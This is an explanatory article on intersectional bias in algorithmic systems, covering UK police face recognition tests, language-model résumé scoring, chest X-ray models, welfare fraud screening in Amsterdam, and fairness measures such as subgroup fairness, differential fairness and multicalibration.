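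The rates in the table are better for comparing groups than for predicting the results of real searches. The national database is about a hundred times larger than the one in the test, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike. It also has a different mix of people, and poor images change the scores.

The Home Office told Wilding and Boffey that trained officers review every result and that it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant bias". It also asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the searches. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from searches of the national database, although nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a false match. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, called convenience "a weak argument for overriding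 fundamental rights".

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of the bias only shortly before the test results were published. Its deputy commissioner said in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing that nobody had told the regulator, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

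### The replacement algorithm

The new algorithm comes from the company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test with the same volunteers and almost the same database. Idemia's software scores faces on a different scale. At any threshold from 3052 to 3981, it found every volunteer who was in the database and returned no matches for those who were not, so it made no more errors for Black women than for anyone else.

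Below that range, a gap reappeared, but it was smaller than Cognitec's. At a threshold where 2 per cent of all searches returned a wrong person, the rate was 3.8 per cent for Black women and 0.8 per cent for Black men. At a lower threshold, where the overall rate was 5 per cent, it was 9.1 per cent for Black women and 3.6 per cent for Black men. The differences between the six groups were not statistically significant at either threshold.

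At thresholds above the range, the software made no false matches but began to miss people. At a threshold of 7727, it found Black women in 90.2 per cent of the searches where it should have, the lowest rate of any group. The rate for Black men was 95.3 per cent. Cognitec's software had missed Black men most often, so replacing the algorithm changed which group was missed most.

The Home Office's statement about the new algorithm is therefore accurate for some thresholds and for photographs like these. It offers less assurance about blurred images and a database of 19 million. The laboratory also counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, and with 60 Black women in the test, a real difference might not reach significance. The gap could also return if forces again persuade their chiefs to lower a threshold because it gives them too few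 leads.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) also found that the choice of threshold affected the results. Live systems compare passers-by with a watchlist, and for this test volunteers walked past police cameras in busy London streets. At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, only three volunteers (an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man) triggered a false alert, even with a watchlist of 180,000. At 50, false alert rates differed significantly by ethnicity and gender, and the laboratory judged the system not equitable with a watchlist of 18,000. At 55, Black men had the highest rate of correct matches and white men the lowest, the opposite of what Cognitec's results might suggest, but these differences could be due to chance.

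A false match in a live search affects the person in front of the camera. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, brought a legal case against the Metropolitan Police after live cameras in London misidentified him. According to Wilding and Boffey, he said officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

### The position in late 2026

The inspectorate's review of retrospective searches, published in November 2026, weakens the Home Office's argument that human checks protect people from the software's mistakes. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence and that they had to make further enquiries before acting. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Some users uploaded blurred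 images or images with several faces. Forces had also kept custody images that they should have deleted, which exposes more people to false matches.

In 2025, the same inspectorate had urged forces to run more of these searches, "fully exploit" the technology and check images against the national database before closing an investigation, as Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reported. Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74 per cent returned at least one possible match, according to inspectorate figures in *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. If that percentage is comparable with the police chiefs' earlier figures, forces were probably still using a permissive setting for much of that year, since the chiefs recorded only 14 per cent under the higher threshold.

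The inspectors also found that the law had not kept up with the technology. The government had promised legislation a week earlier. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes specific powers and duties for the bodies that use face recognition, and an independent regulator that could monitor them and enforce standards.

In the laboratory's test at a threshold of 0.8, Cognitec's software returned a wrong person in about one in 250 searches for Black men and one in ten for Black women. The inspectorate reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. If it meant Cognitec's algorithm, that description is too broad, because an officer who knew only this would not know to take particular care when the software returned a match for a Black woman.

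## What studies of hiring, medicine and welfare found

Black women had by far the highest false positive rate in the test of Cognitec's police software. Employers now use language models to score and rank job applicants, and two of the largest early hiring experiments found that Black men did worst or nearly worst.

### An experiment with 361,000 résumés

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An, Huang and colleagues created about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew each applicant's education, work experience and skills at random from real-world data, then randomly assigned a name that suggested a race and a gender. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, scored every résumé from 0 to 100. If the model ignored names, the groups should have had almost the same average score.

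| Comparison | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| Women compared with men | +0.452 |
| Black compared with white applicants | −0.074 |
| Black women compared with white men | +0.379 |
| White women compared with white men | +0.223 |
| Black men compared with white men | −0.303 |

A Black man scored 0.303 points less than an equally qualified white man, while a Black woman scored 0.156 points more than an equally qualified white woman. These differences average about −0.074, so an auditor who compared only races would have found a gap that is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and would probably have concluded that race hardly mattered. An auditor who compared only genders would have correctly found that women did better, but not that their lead over men was three times as large among Black applicants as among white ones.

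Disadvantages therefore do not always add up. Black women scored highest, although they would be expected to score lowest if being Black and being a woman each lowered an applicant's chances. The result fits better with Crenshaw's argument that a combination of identities can lead to treatment that is not the sum of its parts. She was writing about Black women, but the same reasoning applies to Black men.

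The gaps are small. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35 per cent of applicants would get through. Compared with a similar white man, a Black man would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to advance, and a Black woman 1.7 points more likely. With equal numbers in each group, the impact ratio between Black men and Black women would be about 0.91, so the model would pass the four-fifths rule even if the auditor checked all four subgroups, despite turning away 14 more of every 1,000 Black men than of similar white men.

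The version An and colleagues published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025 covered five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All five scored women higher. In their summary for VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the researchers write that "most" models scored Black men below white men, but a few lines later they write that the pattern was consistent across all five, so "most" is the safer reading. They suspect that the models learned stereotypes about Black men from internet text, or that developers overcorrected for some biases and introduced others, but they tested neither explanation.

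Names test ascribed identity, and Nadia's Egyptian surname would not clearly place her in any of the four groups.

### Ranking real résumés

Some employers use software earlier in the process, to pull the most relevant résumés out of a large pile. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three language models that turn a text into a long list of numbers. To compare a résumé with a job description, the software measures the angle between their two lists:

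similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two lists when drawn as arrows. The closer the result is to 1, the more alike the texts. Wilson and Caliskan confirmed that résumés scored higher with job descriptions from their own occupation than with those from other occupations, by 0.0437 on average.

Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* describes a study that put names associated with Black and white men and women on more than 550 real résumés and made over three million comparisons with job descriptions. White names came out ahead in 85.1 per cent of tests, Black names in 8.6 per cent, and the two were level in 6.3 per cent. These percentages show how often each group came out ahead, not by how much, so they cannot be compared directly with the 1.4-point penalty that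 An and colleagues found.

Wilson and Caliskan identified Black men's names as highly disfavoured by the models they tested. The University of Washington (2024), where they did the work, reported that the models never preferred a Black man's name to a white man's. An audit that checked race and gender separately would have found bias against Black applicants and a preference for men's names, and an auditor who combined the two results would have worried most about Black women.

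### Hiring audits from 2026

By contrast, most newer models favour Black candidates. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of candidates who differed only in name, asking whether to invite each one to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of Black and white candidates. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, chose to invite white candidates 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black candidates by 0.4 to 3.0 points and four showed no significant gap.

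GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.92 points, although it had favoured women when An and colleagues asked it for a score out of 100. The two teams used different job adverts, résumés and questions, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. But a model's gender preference is evidently too unstable for an employer to rely on somebody else's test.

Gao and colleagues included candidates of all four combinations of race and gender but reported results for race and gender separately. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, showed no significant gap by race and favoured women by 5.8 points. A model that penalised Black men and favoured Black women by the same amount would also show no gap by race, so we cannot tell from these figures whether the penalty for Black men has gone. Wang, Shen and Thaler's experiment with 29 models found an advantage for Black candidates and no significant extra effect from combining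 labels, which suggests that Black men in their test did no worse than white men.

Not all hiring software favours Black applicants. Researchers at Stanford (2026) studied real applicants who had played games designed by the company Pymetrics to measure traits such as focus and generosity. An algorithm then sorted the applicants into "recommend" and "do not recommend". The researchers applied the four-fifths rule and found bias against Black and Asian applicants.

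### Missed disease in chest X-rays

An X-ray program can harm an ill patient by classifying her as healthy, because she may then go without treatment. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, found that programs trained on X-rays labelled with diseases made this mistake more often with patients from under-served groups. A newer program, CheXzero, learned by matching X-rays with radiologists' written reports, so in theory it had less chance to learn bias from the labels.

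Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, checked whether it had. Their largest dataset held 357,167 X-rays of 61,927 patients at a Boston hospital, including 55,611 images of Black patients. They measured how often the model missed disease:

underdiagnosis rate = diseased X-rays labelled "no finding" ÷ all diseased X-rays

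This false positive rate is the share of sick patients wrongly flagged as healthy, so a high rate is bad for patients. It was higher for women, for Black patients and for people aged 18 to 40, and substantially higher for Black women, whose rate Yang and colleagues show only in a chart. Among women, the rate was about 20 percentage points higher for those aged 18 to 40 than for those over 80. A comparison of women with men would have averaged this difference away.

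A single-axis audit would have been more useful for Black women here than in hiring. It would have shown that the model did worse for women and for Black patients, and both findings apply to Black women, although it would have understated how often the model missed their illnesses. Yang and colleagues do not report a test for an interaction between race and sex, so the harm to Black women may be no more than the sum of the two separate effects.

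They also compared the model with three radiologists on 666 X-rays from a hospital in California. For all three conditions in the main comparison, the model's gaps between groups were larger than the radiologists', especially the gap between white men and Black women. The reported p-values, which measure how easily chance could produce a result, are implausibly small, with one below 10⁻²⁰⁰. They probably reflect the 1,000 times a computer resampled the images, not the number of patients. The Boston data are much stronger evidence, because the 666 images probably include very few Black women. Black patients account for about 5 per cent of the full Californian dataset and women for about 41 per cent. If the 666 images have a similar mix, only about 15 show Black women, and fewer still show a Black woman with any particular disease.

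An audit's findings also depend on which errors it counts. The model was less likely to diagnose disease in healthy patients from the groups whose diseases it missed most often. An auditor who counted only false alarms could have concluded that the model worked well for Black women.

CheXzero was not given the patients' race or sex, but its internal data contained a good deal of information about both. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on that data for 480 X-rays, and it identified Black women with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The radiologists guessed race barely better than chance. Deleting the race column from a dataset would therefore not stop such a model from treating races differently. Yang and colleagues think this hidden information may explain the missed diagnoses, but they did not establish this. When they added demographic details to the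 model's instructions, the gaps shrank for lung opacity but not for pneumonia.

Language models work quite differently, and two studies of them from 2026 found less bias. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested three models, including GPT-5, on 286 cases, each in eight versions that differed only in the patient's race and sex. With basic instructions, the models showed ten significant differences in accuracy, four of them lower accuracy for Black patients. When the models were told to reason step by step, they showed no significant differences.

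Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, used the same eight-version design to ask 17 models how much pain a patient was in and whether to prescribe opioids. In their main panel, none of 1,386 comparisons with a white male patient remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. They are confident about the pain ratings, but their first study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points for opioids. The choice of model made a far larger difference, since the same white man received the higher opioid dose in 6 to 93 per cent of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

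### Multiple-choice tests of language models

Some researchers test language models for bias beyond specific uses such as hiring and medicine, with sets of questions designed to elicit stereotyped answers. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, April 2026) tested six models on one such set, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. In one question, a Black man and then a white woman approach somebody sitting under a tree, and the model has to say who was trying to buy drugs. In the short version, the right answer is that nobody can tell. A longer version adds that the man was lost and the woman wanted to buy cannabis.

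On the short questions about race and gender, five of the six models correctly declined to choose at least 99 per cent of the time. Llama 3 did so only 24 per cent of the time. The other five made so few choices that there is almost no data for finding differences between subgroups in their answers.

The clearest sign of bias came from the longer questions about race and social class. GPT-4o was right 79 per cent of the time when the correct answer fitted a stereotype and 67 per cent when it contradicted one, and the other five models showed similar gaps.

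Boufaied and colleagues also calculated two measures of fairness between subgroups. The first finds the subgroup with the largest value of

|overall favourable rate − subgroup's favourable rate| × subgroup's share of the data

The results were all between 0.00 and 0.03, which the paper describes as low disparity. That description is too generous. The benchmark's 15 racial and ethnic labels and two genders make 30 combinations. If all 30 were equally common, the measure could never go much above 0.03, however badly a model treated one of them, and a value of 0.02 would mean a gap of 60 percentage points.

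The second measure, differential fairness, is the logarithm of the largest ratio between any two subgroups' rates of favourable answers. Llama 3 scored 2.37 on the longer race and gender questions, so one subgroup received favourable answers about 11 times as often as another. For the other five models the ratio was infinite, because at least one subgroup received no favourable answers. The measure cannot show whether that is a serious pattern or an accident in a handful of questions. It can also make a model look fairer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4 scored a perfect 0 on the short race and gender questions because it never chose a person.

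The same five models scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on a third measure, for stereotyped answers, on the longer race and gender questions. A score of 1 means that every answer naming a person matched the stereotype. But the five models were right 84 to 93 per cent of the time, so nearly all the correct answers must have matched the stereotype too, and a model that made no mistakes would also have scored close to 1. The table may also contain a copying error, because for all six models this score is identical to the reported accuracy on questions whose answer contradicts a stereotype. Until somebody checks, the finding that most of the models do better on those questions deserves little weight.

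None of these measures shows which subgroup is worst off. The results tables have one row per model and question set and give no rates for Black women or any other subgroup, so an employer or hospital could not use them to decide whom to protect.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to remove bias from Smart Check, a system for selecting which welfare applications to investigate, before using it on the public. Caseworkers had been making that selection by hand. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, so a wrong flag harms an applicant even if they eventually get the money. The city gave journalists its documents, several versions of the model and summary data. The journalists' findings appear in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes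 Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

Smart Check scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and whether they had received benefits before. It did not use gender, nationality or age. But it had learned from about 3,400 past investigations and could repeat any bias in them.

The city first tried the model on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14 per cent more often than women. The caseworkers had the opposite habit of wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. How unfair the first model looked depended on the measure:

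| Measure, first model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures. Dutch applicants did worse on the fourth, because flags against them were more likely to be wrong. The city chose to equalise the second measure, the share of each group wrongly flagged, so that needless investigations would fall equally on both groups. That measure is the share of the group flagged (the first measure) multiplied by the share of those flags that are wrong (the fourth). If the model flags one group more often, the city can therefore equalise the second measure only if flags against the other group are wrong more often.

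To correct the bias, the city reweighted the past cases used to train the model. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western ones. Among cases that had not, it did the reverse. The retrained model wrongly flagged the two groups about equally often. The *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check in the government's online Algorithm Register described the model as treating groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

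In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. This time the model wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than the city had planned and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications with errors. The city ended the trial that November and left the decisions to its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected.

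### How correcting one label can move the harm

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned officials about the correction before the trial. He wrote that equal treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee fair treatment of migrant women. The city released results separately for each of eight groupings, such as gender and citizenship, so outsiders can't check whether he was right.

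Suppose a city has 100 honest applicants in each of four groups.

| Group | Wrongly flagged before correction | Wrongly flagged after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch men | 10 | 10 |
| Dutch women | 10 | 20 |
| Migrant men | 30 | 10 |
| Migrant women | 10 | 20 |

The software has no data on nationality, so retraining can only change how much it relies on other facts. At first, it flags frequent changes of address as suspicious, which are common among migrant men. After the correction, it relies less on addresses and more on whether someone has received benefits before, which is common among women.

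Before the correction, the model wrongly flagged 20 per cent of migrants and 10 per cent of Dutch applicants. Both rates are now 15 per cent, so the correction would look like a complete success in an audit by nationality. But the rate for women has doubled from 10 to 20 per cent. Migrant women, who belong to the group the city set out to help, are now twice as likely to face a needless investigation.

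In Amsterdam the reversal may have had other causes. It appeared only with new applicants, who may have differed from the earlier ones, and the sample of 1,600 applications was small. Investigators also decided which flags were wrong, and the city admitted that such judgements were subjective. Lighthouse Reports' figures for parents are better evidence that the correction itself shifted harm, because they compare the model before and after reweighting. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and the gap grew after the correction. The city had not checked how the model treated parents.

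Selection has the same problem. According to *Quota-based debiasing can decrease representation of the most under-represented groups*, a quota that balances one attribute can leave even fewer places for people who were already under-represented on another.

### Why the worst-off group changes

The results for Black women differ sharply between these studies. GPT-3.5 gave them the highest scores, but they were among the patients whose diseases CheXzero missed most often, and the pain study found no reliable difference. The results differ partly because the tasks have little in common. GPT-3.5's scores depended on the name on a résumé, while CheXzero analyzed chest X-rays.

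Even within hiring, bias can depend on the job and how the employer describes it. Young and Matthews report that Kitahara and Yamaguchi, in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), found that the language of job adverts triggers gender and racial bias in six models. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés for six race and gender groups with résumés that had no name, and found penalties and rewards that varied by model and by job. For a human resources job, one version of Gemini penalised only Black men. That result could be due to chance because there were so many combinations to test, and the paper calls it exploratory.

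Chance findings are a concern in this literature. Young and Matthews describe a preregistered 2026 replication by Vohra and Ravikiran that tested names in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and switching between asking a model to rate applicants and asking it to rank them made about as much difference as changing the applicants' names. Some published subgroup effects, including some of those for Black men, may therefore depend as much on how researchers posed the question as on the model.

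An auditor cannot safely choose one subgroup in advance based on earlier studies. An auditor who had read only An and colleagues would look for a penalty against Black men, and could overlook the women whose illnesses CheXzero missed.

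## Testing every combination of labels and the problem of small groups

An auditor who cannot know in advance which subgroup a system treats worst can test every combination of labels in her data. Until recently, few researchers did this. In *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022) found that only 7 of 26 widely cited papers proposing fairness algorithms reported results on more than one axis of identity. The usual obstacle is a shortage of data. Intersectional subgroups tend to be small, which makes it hard to verify that a system treats all of them fairly (Himmelreich, Hsu and colleagues, 2025, *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*).

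### Subgroup fairness

Kearns and colleagues, who named fairness gerrymandering, also proposed a test for it. The auditor first decides how to form groups, for example by taking every combination of race, sex and age band. For each group, she multiplies its share of the population by its gap from the overall rate, and compares the result with a limit, γ (gamma), that she has set beforehand:

group's share of the population × |overall selection rate − group's selection rate| ≤ γ

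The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap matters, not its direction. To test false positives, she uses false positive rates, and the share includes only group members the system should not flag.

The employer that selected 417 of 1,000 applicants passed the four-fifths rule on race and on sex. Under subgroup fairness, its results look like this:

| Applicants | Share of applicants | Selection rate | Gap from 41.7% | Share × gap |
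|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.4 | 40% | 1.7 points | 0.007 |
| White women | 0.3 | 45% | 3.3 points | 0.010 |
| Black men | 0.2 | 48% | 6.3 points | 0.013 |
| Black women | 0.1 | 26% | 15.7 points | 0.016 |

With γ at 0.015, the employer fails and the test correctly identifies Black women, but the employer passes if γ is raised to 0.02. Although Black women's gap is two and a half times as large as Black men's, the two groups' weighted figures are close because half as many Black women as Black men applied.

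The first version of the paper instead set a maximum gap and ignored every group below a minimum share of the population. With a minimum of 5 per cent and a maximum gap of 10 points, this employer would fail. A group with 5.1 per cent of the applicants would have full protection, but would lose all of it if its share fell to 4.9 per cent. The later version removes this cutoff and reduces protection steadily as a group gets smaller.

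Kearns and colleagues had good reason to limit which groups an auditor can test. Any model that makes mistakes is unfair to the group "people it got wrong", so an auditor who could define groups after seeing the results would fail every such model. The auditor therefore has to define the groups beforehand from protected attributes. The test then limits only the average treatment of each group, so it doesn't guarantee fair treatment for any individual member.

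### Searching for the worst-treated group

With three or four attributes, a computer can check every combination. Thirty yes-or-no attributes give over a billion combinations, so an auditor would need a shortcut. Kearns and colleagues proved that no shortcut is fast in every case, under standard assumptions in computer science.

Their proof connects auditing to prediction. If a model selects Black women much less often than other people, then knowing that an applicant is a Black woman helps to predict the model's decision. The reverse also holds when the model selects about half of all applicants, because a rule that predicts its decisions well from protected attributes identifies a group with an unusual selection rate. Finding such a group is therefore about as hard as agnostic learning, which means finding a good predictive rule when no rule fits perfectly. Computer scientists have shown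 that agnostic learning is intractable in the worst case, even for simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes.

Worst cases may be rare in practice, and ordinary machine learning often finds good rules for problems that are hard in theory. An auditor can train a program to predict a lender's decisions from race, sex and age alone, then look at which groups have different predicted outcomes. She can check any gap this reveals by counting the actual decisions, but finding no gap is weaker evidence because the program may have missed a group.

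Most auditors who test every combination of labels will run short of data before computing power becomes a problem. Splitting each of the 18 protected attributes in the Communities and Crime data in two gives more than 262,000 combinations, but the dataset has only 1,994 records.

To train a model that passes the test, Kearns and colleagues set up a contest between two programs, the Learner and the Auditor. In each round, the Learner picks a model that keeps the total of errors and penalties low. The Auditor then finds the group with the largest violation and adds a penalty for it. Penalties build up on any group that the Learner's models keep treating badly, until a model that treats the group better has a lower total.

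The final system is a mixture of the models from all the rounds. It picks one of them at random for each decision, which has the drawback that two identical applicants can get different answers. Kearns and colleagues proved that the system's error is within a chosen margin of the lowest possible under the limit, and that no group exceeds γ by much more than that margin. The proof assumes that both programs can solve their search problems, which are hard in the worst case. In their experiments, the researchers used a simpler and faster contest with a weaker guarantee, which is only that it eventually converges.

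### Differential fairness

Differential fairness, one of the measures that Boufaied and colleagues applied to language models, comes from James Foulds and colleagues. It limits ratios and leaves group size out. Himmelreich and colleagues give a general form of it:

e^(−ε) ≤ rate for group G ÷ rate for group G′ ≤ e^ε, for every pair of subgroups G and G′

Here e is the constant 2.718, and ε (epsilon) sets how much inequality the auditor will accept. If ε is 0, all the rates must be equal. At the employer with 1,000 applicants, the largest ratio is 48 ÷ 26, or 1.85, so the employer meets the definition only if ε is at least 0.61. An ε of 0.22 allows ratios up to 1.25, which is equivalent to applying the four-fifths rule to every pair of subgroups.

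In principle, the smallest subgroup gets the same protection as the largest. The limit also holds for broader groups such as women and men. Each group's rate is an average of its subgroups' rates, so the ratio between women and men can't be worse than the worst ratio between subgroups.

Small subgroups make the measure erratic. If an employer rejects all five applicants from one subgroup, the ratio becomes infinite, as it did for most of those language models. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) note that Foulds and his colleagues handle sparse data with a Bayesian model, which combines the counts with a prior assumption. In the simplest case, this amounts to adding imaginary people to each subgroup. Adding one selected and one rejected applicant would turn 0 out of 5 into 1 out of 7, or 14 per cent. Adding two of each would give 2 out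 of 9, or 22 per cent. With so few real applicants, the result depends heavily on how many imaginary ones the auditor adds.

### Multicalibration

Many systems produce a probability instead of a yes or no. A lender's model might give Nadia a 60 per cent chance of repaying her mortgage. The model is calibrated for a group if about 60 per cent of the group's members with that score repay, and repayment rates also roughly match every other score.

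A model that is calibrated for a group can still treat people in it badly. Suppose half of the Black women who apply for a loan have steady jobs and an 80 per cent chance of repaying, and the other half have a 40 per cent chance. If the model gives all of them 60 per cent, it is calibrated for Black women. But a lender that requires 70 per cent will reject them all, including the women with steady jobs, whose actual chance of repaying is high enough.

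Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed multicalibration, which applies the requirement to every group in a large collection. For each group and each score v:

|v − actual repayment rate among group members who scored v| ≤ α

The collection can contain any group that a simple rule picks out from the data, such as a combination of four attributes, as long as the group makes up more than a minimum share of the population. The rule does not have to mention a protected attribute. If the lender records employment, "Black women with steady jobs" can be one of the groups, and the model then has to raise their scores to about 80.

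The training procedure starts with any set of predictions and looks for a group in which the outcomes at some score do not match that score. When it finds that women with steady jobs who scored 60 repay 80 per cent of the time, it raises those scores. The change may upset the calibration of an overlapping group, so the procedure searches again and stops only when it finds no violation. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that the procedure needs a limited number of corrections. The data required grows slowly with the number of groups but quickly as the minimum group size falls. Finding a miscalibrated group is as hard as agnostic learning, which is the same computational obstacle that subgroup fairness faces.

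Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that a developer can multicalibrate an accurate model with almost no increase in its average squared error, because the corrections move its predictions closer to the truth.

Multicalibration does not equalise error rates, and its designers did not want it to. They use the example of Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. An accurate genetic test should give Ashkenazi customers higher risks on average, even if more of those who stay healthy get a false alarm. The argument is convincing for a genetic disease but much weaker when discrimination has shaped the outcome. For example, a multicalibrated version of Amsterdam's Smart Check would have matched past investigators' findings for every group, including any bias in those findings. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that their definition does not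 address unfair data.

### Protecting whichever group does worst

Ordinary training minimises the average error over everyone. Worst-group methods, which researchers call minimax fairness or distributionally robust optimisation depending on the details, minimise the error of the group with the highest error:

choose the model for which the largest error(G), over all groups G, is as small as possible

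Suppose a hospital can choose between two models, and Black women are a tenth of its patients. Model A misdiagnoses 5 per cent of other patients and 30 per cent of Black women, or 7.5 per cent overall. Model B misdiagnoses 10 per cent of other patients and 12 per cent of Black women, or 10.2 per cent overall. Ordinary training would pick A because its overall error is lower, while worst-group training would pick B because its error for the worst-off group is lower. Worst-group training does not require anyone to specify beforehand that Black women need protecting, and if another group becomes the worst off during training, the method shifts to that group.

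The guarantee limits the error for the worst-off group, which sets a ceiling for every group but does not require their errors to be equal. Meeting it may mean more mistakes for most patients, as it does here. A tiny group can also control the result. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) makes a similar criticism of a measure that compares the best-off and worst-off subgroups and requires data on all of them. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) objects that worst-group methods respond to any gap in the data, even one that chance could easily explain. If a model is wrong about four people in a group of eight, the group has a 50 per cent error rate and may determine how the model treats everyone else.

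### How quickly the numbers run out

Every yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of subgroups, and attributes with more values increase it faster. Himmelreich and colleagues worked through a modest European list of three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities:

2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 subgroups

The list leaves out age, which European law protects. An audit of 10,000 people would have an average of fewer than four in each subgroup, and many would be empty because people are not spread evenly. Auditors often cannot just collect more records, because checking whether each prediction was right is expensive.

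A confidence interval shows what a small subgroup can reveal. For accuracy, the share of decisions that a model gets right, Himmelreich and colleagues use

accuracy ± 1.64 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ number of people)

An interval calculated this way contains the true accuracy about nine times in ten. Here it is for two subgroups with the same measured accuracy:

| | Subgroup of 30 | Subgroup of 1,000 |
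|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 24 | 800 |
| Measured accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Standard error | 7.3 points | 1.3 points |
| Interval | 68% to 92% | 78% to 82% |

The model might be very accurate for the smaller subgroup or wrong about nearly a third of its members. An auditor needs about four times as many people to halve the width of a confidence interval.

Testing thousands of subgroups also produces false alarms. If an auditor ran 2,592 separate tests on a perfectly fair system at the usual 5 per cent level, about 130 of them would show a gap by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests. This raises the 1.64 in the formula to about 4.1, and the margin for a subgroup of 30 from 12 points to 30. With this correction, an auditor could hardly ever detect bad treatment of a subgroup of 30.

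### The objection to weighting by size

Kearns and colleagues multiply each gap by the group's share of the population because data on small groups are scarce. Rates for tiny groups are mostly noise, and the multiplication keeps that noise from determining the result. Himmelreich and colleagues reply that it also leaves the smallest groups almost unprotected. With γ at 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1 per cent of the population can never fail the test, because its gap cannot exceed 1. In a country of 60 million, that group could have nearly 600,000 members. The first measure that Boufaied and colleagues used has the same weakness.

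They propose three requirements for any measure of intersectional fairness. "Minimal justice" forbids a lower standard for some groups than for others, which rules out weighting groups by size. "Consistent conceptualization" means applying one idea of fairness to everyone. The limit that Molina and Loiseau proved fails this requirement because it lets an auditor exclude a small share of comparisons, however severe the discrimination in them. "Incentive compatibility" means an organisation should not be able to improve its score by collecting less data or by making predictions it knows are wrong. Statistical parity can reward such predictions. If an employer knew exactly who was qualified, and the qualified share differed between groups, it could reach parity only by misjudging somebody.

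To show how weighting affects data collection, they imagine a model that is right for 85 per cent of people overall but only 15 per cent of one group, a gap of 0.7. If the group makes up 1 per cent of the data, the weighted gap is 0.7 × 0.01, or 0.007, and the model passes when γ is 0.01. If the developer collects more data on the group, raising its share to 20 per cent, the weighted gap becomes 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.14, and the same model fails badly. The example holds overall accuracy fixed, although the group's larger share would lower it to about 72 per cent. The weighted gap would then be about 0.11, and the model would still fail.

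Kearns and colleagues have a partial defence. They define a group's share by the population the data come from, so a developer with a representative sample could not shrink the group's share by neglecting it. But Himmelreich and colleagues point out that disadvantaged groups are often under-represented in data. Even a representative sample would not resolve their complaint about minimal justice, because a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population would still have almost no protection.

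### The optimist and the pessimist

Himmelreich and colleagues suggest replacing equality with a minimum standard, such as 75 per cent accuracy for every group. Their "optimist" presumes the model meets the standard and rejects it only if some group's interval lies entirely below 75 per cent. Their "pessimist" presumes the model does not meet the standard and accepts it only if every group's interval lies entirely above 75 per cent.

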